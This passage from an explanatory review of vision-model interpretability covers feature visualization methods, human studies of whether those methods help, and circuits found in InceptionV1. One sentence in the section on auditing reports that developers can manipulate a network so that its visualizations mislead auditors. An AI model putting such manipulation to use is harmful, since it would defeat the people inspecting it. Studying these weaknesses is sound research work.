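Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and E<sub>τ</sub> is an average over random transformations τ. People rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects, so changing only the phases can still produce recognisable shapes. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize. The only transformations the method needs are random crops and a little added noise. Fel and colleagues used a ResNetV2 network to make images of ImageNet classes, then gave them to VGG16, a different classifier. VGG16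 picked the intended class for 90% of the MACO images and 20% of those from the 2017 method.

More readable images don't always activate the target more strongly. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real ones. Similarly, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2 (2026)* found that, in a model of brain responses, the image with the highest predicted activation in a face-selective region wasn't the most face-like. MACO uses a fixed mix of frequencies, so it can't accurately show a feature that depends on an unusual mix.

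Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced maximizing activation with matching real images. They chose real images that activate a neuron or belong to a class, then optimized a new image until the activations it caused in earlier layers had a similar distribution. This discourages endless repetition of one pattern. When the methods were applied to ResNet50, CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, identified the class of 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 13% for MACO, 7% for the 2017 method and 69% for real photographs. But VITAL gives up some of the independence from photographs that made optimization attractive. If every reference image of a beak contains grass, the optimized image will tend to contain grass too. To limit this, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target neuron.

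These results are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 assigned only 29% of MACO images to the class they were made to maximize. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, which may explain some of the gap. The quality of these images seems to depend heavily on the set-up, and it seems safest to be cautious when a new method wins a comparison run by its inventors.

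Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as a learned prior. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for a text prompt that leads a diffusion model to make images that activate the target. Zhou and colleagues object that many features are hard to put into words, and they use the feature's gradient to guide the diffusion model directly. They aim to draw images from this distribution:

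q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how likely an image is, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β controls how strongly the activation counts. Instead of one extreme image, this gives a range of plausible images that favour the feature. In a small blinded study on 100 features, four people gave these images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for clarity, against 1.92 for MACO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior built on natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network really uses, which is the old objection to learned priors.

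Carnemolla and colleagues say that activation maximization was once central to interpretability but has made limited progress in recent years. The 2017 techniques are still used, often to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes such features with total variation and random transformations, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does so in a scaled Fourier space. Szokalski and Modrzejewski extended the method to the inside of a diffusion model. They kept most of the earlier regularizers but also had to start from a generated image that already expressed the feature, because starting without one gave only noise in every case they tried.

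*Feature Accentuation* (2024) also replaces the random starting image, but with a real photograph. The method exaggerates whatever a feature responds to in that photograph, so it can help explain a particular activation instead of giving one picture for the whole feature. Researchers still usually use unmodified photographs, though. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes it as common practice for sparse autoencoders on vision models to retrieve the images or image regions that most activate a feature.

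## Do feature visualizations show what a neuron does?

If you know what a neuron responds to, you should be able to predict how it will react to a new photograph. Researchers published optimized images for more than a decade before anyone tested whether these images help people make such predictions about neurons inside a network. The main tests came out between 2020 and 2024, and feature visualization did worse than many of its users expected.

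### Predicting which photograph a neuron prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these tests in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a neuron very strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strong one. As a guide, they had nine reference images that strongly activated the same neuron and nine that activated it very little. The references were optimized images in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

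The ten participants were right in 82% of trials with optimized images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same set-up gave 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs.

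People learn something about a neuron from optimized images, but they learn more from photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the researchers chose neurons at random or picked ones with especially clear images, which is some reassurance that the published pictures weren't unusually good ones. People were about 65% accurate with a single optimized image, which is often all that articles print for each neuron, and 73% accurate with a single photograph.

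Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants were also making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks treat natural images. That seems right for ordinary use, but for safety it also matters how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. *Feature Visualization* suggested in 2017 that methods based on a dataset might be less helpful for such inputs, and this experiment didn't test that.

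*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes the task itself. In its example, the weakly activating reference images make it obvious that a neuron doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out a photograph of corn without knowing what the neuron does detect. Three of Borowski's participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The criticism makes it harder to treat 82% or 92% as a measure of understanding. It probably doesn't change the ranking, since photographs also did better than visualizations when participants saw only strongly activating images.

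The accuracy figures are also close to a best case for both kinds of image, because the researchers chose photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range. Telling apart two photographs with similar activations would be harder.

### Finding the part of the image that matters

According to the second study's project page, comments on the first study from Olah and others prompted a test of the claim that optimization isolates the causes of a neuron's response.

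In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activate a neuron and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knows that a neuron detects beaks should pick the copy in which the square covers the grass instead of the beak.

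The study tested 323 people recruited online and its two first authors, who served as experts. The main comparison had five groups of 50 online participants, and each group saw a different kind of reference image. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that mattered most to the neuron.

| Reference images | Borowski and colleagues: pick the photograph | Zimmermann and colleagues: pick the covered copy |
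|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Both kinds together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred outside the key region | not tested | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image helped, with no significant difference between them, but the benefit was small. Someone who knew nothing about the neuron could get about 63% right by always picking the copy in which the main object was least hidden, or by always picking the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

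This is no evidence for the causal advantage claimed in 2017, but I wouldn't call it strong evidence against it either.

The task may not be sensitive enough to detect a moderate advantage. Even the blurred photographs, which showed participants the most important region, helped no more than the rest, and the two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than everyone else. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the neuron. A square of fixed size also can't neatly cover every feature.

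Defenders of the method can point out that its developers never proposed using it alone. *Feature Visualization* concluded that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and its examples checked optimized images against photographs. The group that saw both kinds of image did no better than the others, which is some evidence against this defence. But those participants typically spent four to nine seconds on a trial and knew nothing about the network's weights. The circuits researchers spent far longer on each neuron, and feature visualization was only one of their seven arguments that curve detectors exist. The human experiments are therefore mainly evidence against treating an optimized image as an explanation that a reader can understand at a glance.

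### Do optimized images and photographs activate the same neurons?

An optimized image might activate a neuron through different earlier neurons than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a sanity check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the class outputs in InceptionV1's last layer because, unlike with hidden neurons, we know what these are supposed to detect. If an optimized image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

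For each layer, the researchers measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images, using a rank correlation. They put the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (s<sub>vis</sub> − s<sub>diff</sub>) / (s<sub>same</sub> − s<sub>diff</sub>)

Here s<sub>vis</sub> is the similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class, s<sub>same</sub> that between two photographs of the same class, and s<sub>diff</sub> that between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.30 in some layer, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.20, and a cat photograph and an optimized cat 0.22, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the optimized cat is as similar to a cat photograph in that layer as another cat photograph is, and a score of 0 would mean that it is only as similar as a photograph of something else.

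The average score across ten randomly chosen classes, with ten optimized images each, stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to optimized cat images than to photographs of pizza. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Low scores in the earliest layers aren't very worrying, since an optimized image could reasonably have different edges and colours from a photograph. Low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because those layers detect parts of objects, and an image optimized for "cat" should share those parts with a photograph of a cat. The rise in scores near the end should be partly discounted, since the optimization directly targets the last layer.

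An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain why optimized images fail the check. Geirhos and colleagues also tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections had much more similar activations than optimized images and photographs did. Optimized images may still fail just because they are much stranger than either collection.

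*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a related effect in an image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. Sparse changes to a white image can bring its encoding close to that of an image of a real object, though a person sees no resemblance. Gradually blending one image into the other often makes the similarity drop sharply before it recovers, which suggests that the two images reach that encoding by different routes. The nearly blank images show that a network can reach similar results from very different inputs, though they aren't feature visualizations.

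Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports this for the class outputs of InceptionV1. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for the hidden neurons that circuits researchers mostly studied, especially those in early layers, where an image has passed through only a few steps. The check can also miss errors. If a neuron detects grass but its optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image could pass the check and still mislead viewers into thinking the neuron detects cows.

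### What the theorems rule out

*Don't trust your eyes* also examines when an optimized image is guaranteed to be informative. Suppose you know which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, and you have to predict its activation for any other image. You could always guess the midpoint between the two known activations and never be wrong by more than half the range.

The theorems show that, for many kinds of function, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a better result. For example, one function of an input x between 0 and 1 stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs steadily from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both are at their lowest at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, so someone who knows only those two points can't tell them apart, even though at x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1.

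Geirhos and colleagues prove this result for:

- arbitrary functions
- neural networks, including those trained to minimize average error
- piecewise affine functions, which consist of straight or flat pieces
- monotonic functions, which never switch between rising and falling.

In all these cases, the two images aren't enough to reliably tell even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Convex functions, which curve only upwards, allow a slightly better bound, but still no reliable prediction. Knowing a limit on how fast the function can change lets you tell which is closer only if the limit is low. The two images are always enough for constant functions and for linear functions with a single input. With more than one input, they may not be enough even for a linear function, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

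The theorems are about the worst case, so they don't contradict the first human experiment, in which people answered a similar question correctly 82% of the time. People's guesses may happen to suit the neurons that training produces, and the theorems imply only that the same guesses would fail for some other functions. Nobody knows how often training produces those functions, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

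The theorems also apply to the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron, so they aren't a reason to prefer photographs to optimized images. They rule out a guarantee based on extreme examples alone, but someone who also reads the weights leading into the neuron has information that the theorems don't account for. This is a good argument for the circuits approach.

If simpler functions are easier to interpret, people should interpret neurons more accurately when they are closer to linear. The researchers checked this with 84 neurons, using human accuracy scores from a 2023 study. Neurons whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps of optimization tended to have higher scores (the correlation between the angle of change and the score was −0.36). But a measure of the whole optimization path's straightness had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the researchers call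 the evidence preliminary.

### Did researchers tune the method until the pictures looked right?

In *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization* (Explainable Intelligent Systems, 2021), Crook points out that feature visualization involves two kinds of optimization. The program adjusts the image to activate the neuron, and researchers adjust the program, keeping the changes that make its images easier to understand.

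Crook compares this to a scientist who tries several analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. The scientist may have found something worth following up, but the result is no longer a fair test of the hypothesis. Similarly, if researchers chose a method because it produces readable pictures, those pictures can't confirm that networks learn features people can understand. The pictures may show only the most understandable part of what a neuron does.

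Published papers show this kind of tuning. *Feature Visualization* recommends maximizing logits because the resulting images have "better visual quality", and judges its preconditioning partly by how much better the images look. Even Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of optimization steps for one figure by eye, noting that there is no principled way to choose it.

Still, tuning can't explain everything. The researchers published images of every neuron in the network, not only the successes. More importantly, participants in the first human experiment used the images to predict real activations that the method's developers hadn't tuned it on. If the method had only produced attractive pictures unrelated to the neurons, participants would have scored near 50%. Crook's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that readable images prove a network is understandable than against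 using the images to get ideas about a particular neuron.

### Which uses survive

Crook thinks exploratory work of this kind is a necessary first step. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network rather than confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with other methods, including photographs. The work on the fur detector roughly followed this pattern.

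Relying on feature visualizations to audit a model that someone else trained is much harder to defend. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a developer can alter a network so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changes. Others have shown how to manipulate which photographs activate a neuron most, so adding those photographs doesn't fully solve the problem.

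Recent work mostly uses the method in the more modest way. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies directions in a network that are supposed to represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It uses optimized images alongside real examples and finds that the two show consistent patterns.

Researchers also evaluate newer methods with more measurements, but not all of these measure understanding. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scores optimized images on how closely they resemble real images of a class and whether other classifiers recognize them, and acknowledges that no single score is enough. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues measure how much more strongly a neuron responds to its optimized images than to control images. An image could score well on that measure without helping a person understand how the neuron responds to photographs.

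A stronger test is to make a prediction from the images and check it on the system being studied. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) does this with the human brain. The researchers used activations from Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, to predict brain scans of people looking at pictures. They then optimized images to produce a high predicted response in chosen brain regions. To validate the method, they showed those images to people in a scanner.

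## What is a circuit, and which ones were found?

A circuit is a set of features in a network together with the weights that connect them. If you know what two neurons respond to, the weights between them should tell you how the network uses one to compute the other. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues based this line of research on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, often just a single neuron, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
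2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The circuits group called all three of its claims speculative. It compared them to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Even the group's first claim about networks was controversial. Some researchers thought that image classifiers relied mostly on texture or on patterns people can't see, and that other researchers had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. The circuits group responded by studying a few neurons in far more detail than anyone had before.

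### Reading the weights between two neurons

In a convolutional layer, the weights from one earlier neuron to one later neuron form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. A weight is positive where the earlier neuron excites the later one and negative where it inhibits it.

This grid of weights is easy to print but hard to interpret without knowing what both neurons respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where you have to name the values it stores before the instructions make sense. They use feature visualizations as the names. Circuit diagrams therefore usually show a small optimized image for each neuron, with the grid of weights between them.

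InceptionV1 has a complication. Before most of its 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, a set of 1 × 1 filters compresses the previous layer into a smaller number of channels, called a bottleneck. These channels tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

W<sub>k,c</sub>(d) = Σ<sub>m</sub> V<sub>k,m</sub>(d) · U<sub>m,c</sub>

U<sub>m,c</sub> is the weight from earlier neuron c to bottleneck channel m, and V<sub>k,m</sub>(d) is the weight from that channel to later neuron k at relative position d. The result, W, can be read like the weights of an ordinary filter.

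But multiplying out the weights ignores the ReLU after the bottleneck. Suppose neurons A and B feed one bottleneck channel with weights of 1 and −1, and the channel feeds a later neuron with a weight of −1. The multiplied-out weights are −1 for A and 1 for B, so B seems to excite the later neuron. If A is 3 and B is 2, the channel's value is 1 and the later neuron receives −1, matching the multiplied-out weights (−3 + 2). But if A is 0 and B is 2, the ReLU turns the channel's −2 into 0, so the later neuron receives 0 instead of 2. B can therefore cancel A's inhibition but can't excite the later neuron by itself.

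Neurons also have many weights. Layer mixed3a has 256 neurons, so a neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 multiplied-out weights. Researchers generally look at the largest ones, so descriptions of circuits cover their strongest connections. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the many small weights contribute.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Layer mixed3b contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These neurons made a good test case because curves fall between edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect, and ears or faces, which many doubted they detect. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible.

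*Zoom In* gives seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

1. **Feature visualization.** Optimizing an image to activate one of the neurons reliably produces curves.
2. **Dataset examples.** The ImageNet images that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. Images that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
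3. **Synthetic examples.** The neurons respond to drawn curves near their own orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** When researchers rotate an image that activates one neuron, its activation gradually falls and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rises.
5. **Implementation.** The weights leading into the neurons describe a method for detecting curves.
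6. **Use.** Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect things that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.
7. **Hand-written weights.** A person who understands the method can write new weights that do much the same job.

The different methods make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, many of the images that most activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, but it also responds strongly to a drawn curve with no clock in it. Those images alone could suggest that the neuron detects clocks.

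*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) quantifies several of these points, mostly for neuron 3b:379. Drawn curves activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. The researchers also drew angles and gradually rounded off the corners. The sharp angles activated the neuron somewhat when one side lined up with part of its preferred curve, and the activation rose as the corners became rounder. This suggests that the neuron responds to curvature, and not just to anything at roughly the right orientation.

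The group also found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. They found similar fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer.

It is harder to show that the neuron doesn't respond to anything else. Across the dataset, 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation, or unrelated images. The strongest activations came mostly from curves, but many of the weaker ones came from images in which he saw no curve.

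To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers multiplied the size of each activation by how often it occurs. If a neuron outputs 1 for 10% of images and 20 for another 1%, the weak activations contribute 0.1 to its average output and the strong ones contribute 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's output.

That is enough to call it mainly a curve detector, but much of its activation comes from images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. When they visualized which mixed3a neurons had caused the activation, they saw faint curves in many of these images. They concluded that, in these cases, 3b:379 seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

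They may be right, but these visualizations aren't an independent check. Each one combines the activations in mixed3a with 3b:379's own weights, which already favour curves, so it could make a messy texture look more curved than it is. Cammarata was also the only labeller, and after looking at hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages. *Zoom In* draws a more cautious conclusion, which is easier to defend, that if anything else activates these neurons, it must be rare or activate them more weakly.

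The group could not fully explain two other details. First, the neurons respond more strongly when short lines meet the curve at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. There are several competing explanations for this "combing". Second, the ten orientations leave gaps. The group thought that neurons that detect two curves at once partly filled these gaps, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in them.

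### How the network builds a curve detector

The main inputs to the ten neurons are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. Here is a simplified version of the 5 × 5 weights from an early detector of arches to a later detector of arches:

```
0   0   0   0   0
0   1   1   1   0
1   0   0   0   1
0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive weights form an arch, surrounded in the real network by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron responds most when short pieces of curve, each at about the right angle, line up along a larger curve. Olah and colleagues describe this as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

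The weights from the early detector for the opposite orientation, a dip, have a similar shape but are negative. If all five positions along the arch contain a small arch with an activation of 1, the sum is 5. If the line is wavy and two positions contain dips instead, the arches add 3 and the dips subtract 2, so the sum is 1.

An early detector at a slightly different angle from the later detector often has larger weights on the side of the curve that it fits better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's orientation.

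The early curve detectors depend on still simpler neurons. According to the safety researcher Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, edge detectors form rough line detectors, which form line detectors and early curve detectors, and these form the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape being detected.

The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to a curve rotated by 180 degrees, but those in the next layer, mixed3b, don't. The negative weights from opposite orientations probably help remove this response. One layer later, in mixed4a, neurons that respond to curves are often better described as object detectors. For example, unit 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles until the researchers saw from the dataset examples that it detects the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle.

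If this account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021), without copying the learned weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researchers then compared the hand-written curve detectors with InceptionV1's on drawn curves and reported that, across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones".

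Shah notes that the hand-written version didn't handle changes in colour and texture the way the original does. The account therefore explains the geometry of curve detection better than it explains why the original works across ordinary photographs. Still, the hand-written version is much stronger evidence for the account than a plausible interpretation of a diagram would be, because a wrong account of the geometry would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves.

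According to Shah, the circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Olah gave the same number for the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. This is less than 1% of InceptionV1's weights. The group had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months.

They could do this partly because the circuit repeats itself. The network detects curves at ten orientations in nearly the same way, and many of the earlier line and edge detectors are also rotated copies of one another. Shah says this symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50, which would leave the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters.

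### Fine detail on one side, blur on the other

Circuits research would be less useful if it only worked for features that most people could guess, such as curve detectors. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe an unexpected feature they found while working through the early layers of InceptionV1.

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth or slowly varying one on the other. This difference often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as at the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also respond to changes in detail where there is no object boundary.

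To test this, the researchers drew images with patterns of different frequencies on each side, then varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered every orientation.

The network does this with two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse or smooth ones. The strongest weights into all the high-low frequency detectors come from these two groups. The researchers separated the groups with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns. They then tested each group on drawn patterns of a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

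A detector for fine detail on the left and blur on the right works roughly like this:

a = ReLU( F<sub>left</sub> − F<sub>right</sub> + B<sub>right</sub> − B<sub>left</sub> )

F is the activation of the fine-texture group, and B is the activation of the blur group. If the left side is fine (F<sub>left</sub> = 1) and the right side is blurred (B<sub>right</sub> = 1), then a is 2. If both sides are fine, the two F terms cancel and a is 0. If the left side is blurred and the right side is fine, the sum is −2 and the ReLU sets a to 0.

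Most of these weights fit the pattern, but the neuron conv2d2 181 is an exception. It already detects a contrast between two textures, so the researchers expected it to feed one of the detectors through a stripe of positive weights down the middle. Instead, it seems to act as just another fine-texture detector.

The next layer mainly uses the high-low frequency detectors to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. For example, mixed3b 345 responds to vertical boundaries whichever side has the fine detail. It combines the detectors' output with evidence from edges and changes of colour. Inhibition, through a negative weight, can also make a neuron respond only where an object continues without a break.

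This boundary detector is also a real case in which multiplied-out weights are misleading. Fine texture on the left can strongly affect the detector, but the direction of the effect depends on what is on the other side. The texture excites one high-low frequency detector and inhibits its mirror image. Both of these excite the boundary detector, mixed3b 345, so the two effects cancel when you multiply the weights through, and fine texture appears to have almost no effect. You can only see its real effect if you include the intermediate layer.

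### Dog heads facing left and right

The same approach works on some more complex features. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found that the network detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they are. The two pathways run side by side for three layers and inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way, which *Zoom In* calls "unioning over cases".

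It's easier to see why the mutual inhibition matters with some numbers. Let the evidence for a left-facing head be L and for a right-facing head be R:

left = ReLU(L − R)

right = ReLU(R − L)

head = left + right

If L is 3 and R is 1, the left detector outputs 2, the right detector outputs 0, and the head detector outputs 2. If you swap L and R, the head detector still outputs 2. But if the image is a jumble of dog parts that makes L and R equal, say 3 each, the head detector outputs 0. This is similar to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

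The weights also encode position. One pair of neurons detects a head together with a neck, and the head excites each neuron only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. When the network combines the two orientations, the positive weights extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up in about the same place for both.

Olah and colleagues argue that claims like this are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is evidence that the neuron matters for direction, but weaker evidence that the account of the pathways is right in every detail, particularly because parts of dogs also influence the later head detectors through more direct routes.

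### Patterns that appear in many circuits

Circuits researchers borrowed the term "motif" from biology, where it means a pattern of connections that recurs in a complex network, such as a network of genes that regulate each other. If many circuits share a motif, understanding it once makes all of them easier to understand. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. One motif is unioning over cases, and a version of it appears as early as the second layer, in neurons that respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

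Equivariance is another motif. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the word for families of neurons that detect transformed copies of the same thing. The standard mathematical definition is:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation. On the left of the equation, g rotates the patch, and on the right it moves each activation to a different place in the list. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the patch by 36 degrees would move every activation to the next neuron. The real spacing is uneven, so the equation holds only approximately.

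The circuits above produce or use this symmetry in three ways. The high-low frequency detectors combine two groups of neurons that respond similarly to all orientations, arranging them at different angles. The dog-head circuit does roughly the reverse, combining two mirrored detectors into one that responds to either direction. The early and later curve detectors both come in rotated copies, so the weights between them depend on the angle between them. The weights are positive if the orientations match and negative if they are opposite.

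Rotation is most common in early layers, and horizontal flips become more common in the middle of the network. Other families contain detectors for different sizes or colours, and dog-head detectors differ in the snout length they respond to. The snout example stretches the mathematical definition quite far.

Some designers build this kind of symmetry into a network on purpose. The researchers trained such a network, roughly based on InceptionV1, to see whether it would learn the same features as an ordinary one. They forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies each and the other half to ignore rotation. The network was very bad at classifying images because nobody had tuned it, but its mixed3b layer still learned families of rotated curve, boundary and fur detectors. The researchers had already identified these families in the ordinary network, so finding them again counts as a successful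 prediction.

There was less evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Schubert and colleagues found that the high-low frequency detectors appeared at similar depths in four networks, 29% to 33% of the way through. In three networks other than InceptionV1, a fine-texture group and a blur group again fed into the detectors.

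*Zoom In* calls its evidence for universality anecdotal. The researchers looked for a few familiar features and found them, but they didn't measure what share of features two networks have in common. These were low-level features, which are the most likely to be useful for any set of photographs. The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether other networks have the same pathways for dog heads.

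### A car feature spread over dog detectors

One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars. Its weights are positive for window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and for wheel detectors in the lower part. Voss and colleagues show this in one picture by optimizing a small image for the combination of inputs at each position, which produces a grid with windows above wheels.

The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues, who had expected a similar car neuron there, called this superposition. A later layer can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

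Here is how three features can fit into two neurons:

| What the image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron that computes ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1) outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Another that computes ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2) outputs 1 only for the dog facing left. This arrangement saves a neuron but occasionally causes a mistake. If dogs facing both ways appear at the same position, neurons 1 and 2 both output 1, and the first of the later neurons outputs 1 as it would for a car.

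Adding neurons to a layer makes room for many more features. A layer of n neurons has only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features along these directions interfere only slightly.

The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixture in the next layer can't be due to an inability to detect cars on their own. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing them saves neurons for more important tasks. This was a plausible guess in 2020, but the car circuit alone doesn't show why training produced the mixture. Researchers at Anthropic later studied the question with a mathematical model.

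Superposition would explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Its feature visualizations contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature, such as a pair of round shapes that could be either eyes or headlights. This makes it different from the dog-head neuron, which responds to two views of the same thing.

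Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. When an early curve detector has a positive weight to a later one, you can say what the weight does. But if a neuron with five meanings has a weight of 0.5 to another neuron with five meanings, all 25 possible connections between those meanings share that weight. Suppose the first neuron responds to both car fronts and cat faces. The network may use the weight because car fronts are evidence for one of the later neuron's meanings, but the same weight also makes cat faces excite that neuron, and other neurons may have to cancel this effect. You can't work out what the weight is for by looking at these two neurons alone.

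In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, the group understood about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers. The group had deliberately started with the early layers, so polysemantic neurons may not be the main reason for the difference. Olah listed as open questions how common polysemantic neurons are and whether anyone could detect them without inspecting each neuron by hand.

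*Zoom In* suggested that researchers might solve this problem by "unfolding" a trained network into a larger one in which each feature has its own neuron, or by finding a way to train networks that don't form polysemantic neurons.

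## Have the claims about features and circuits held up?

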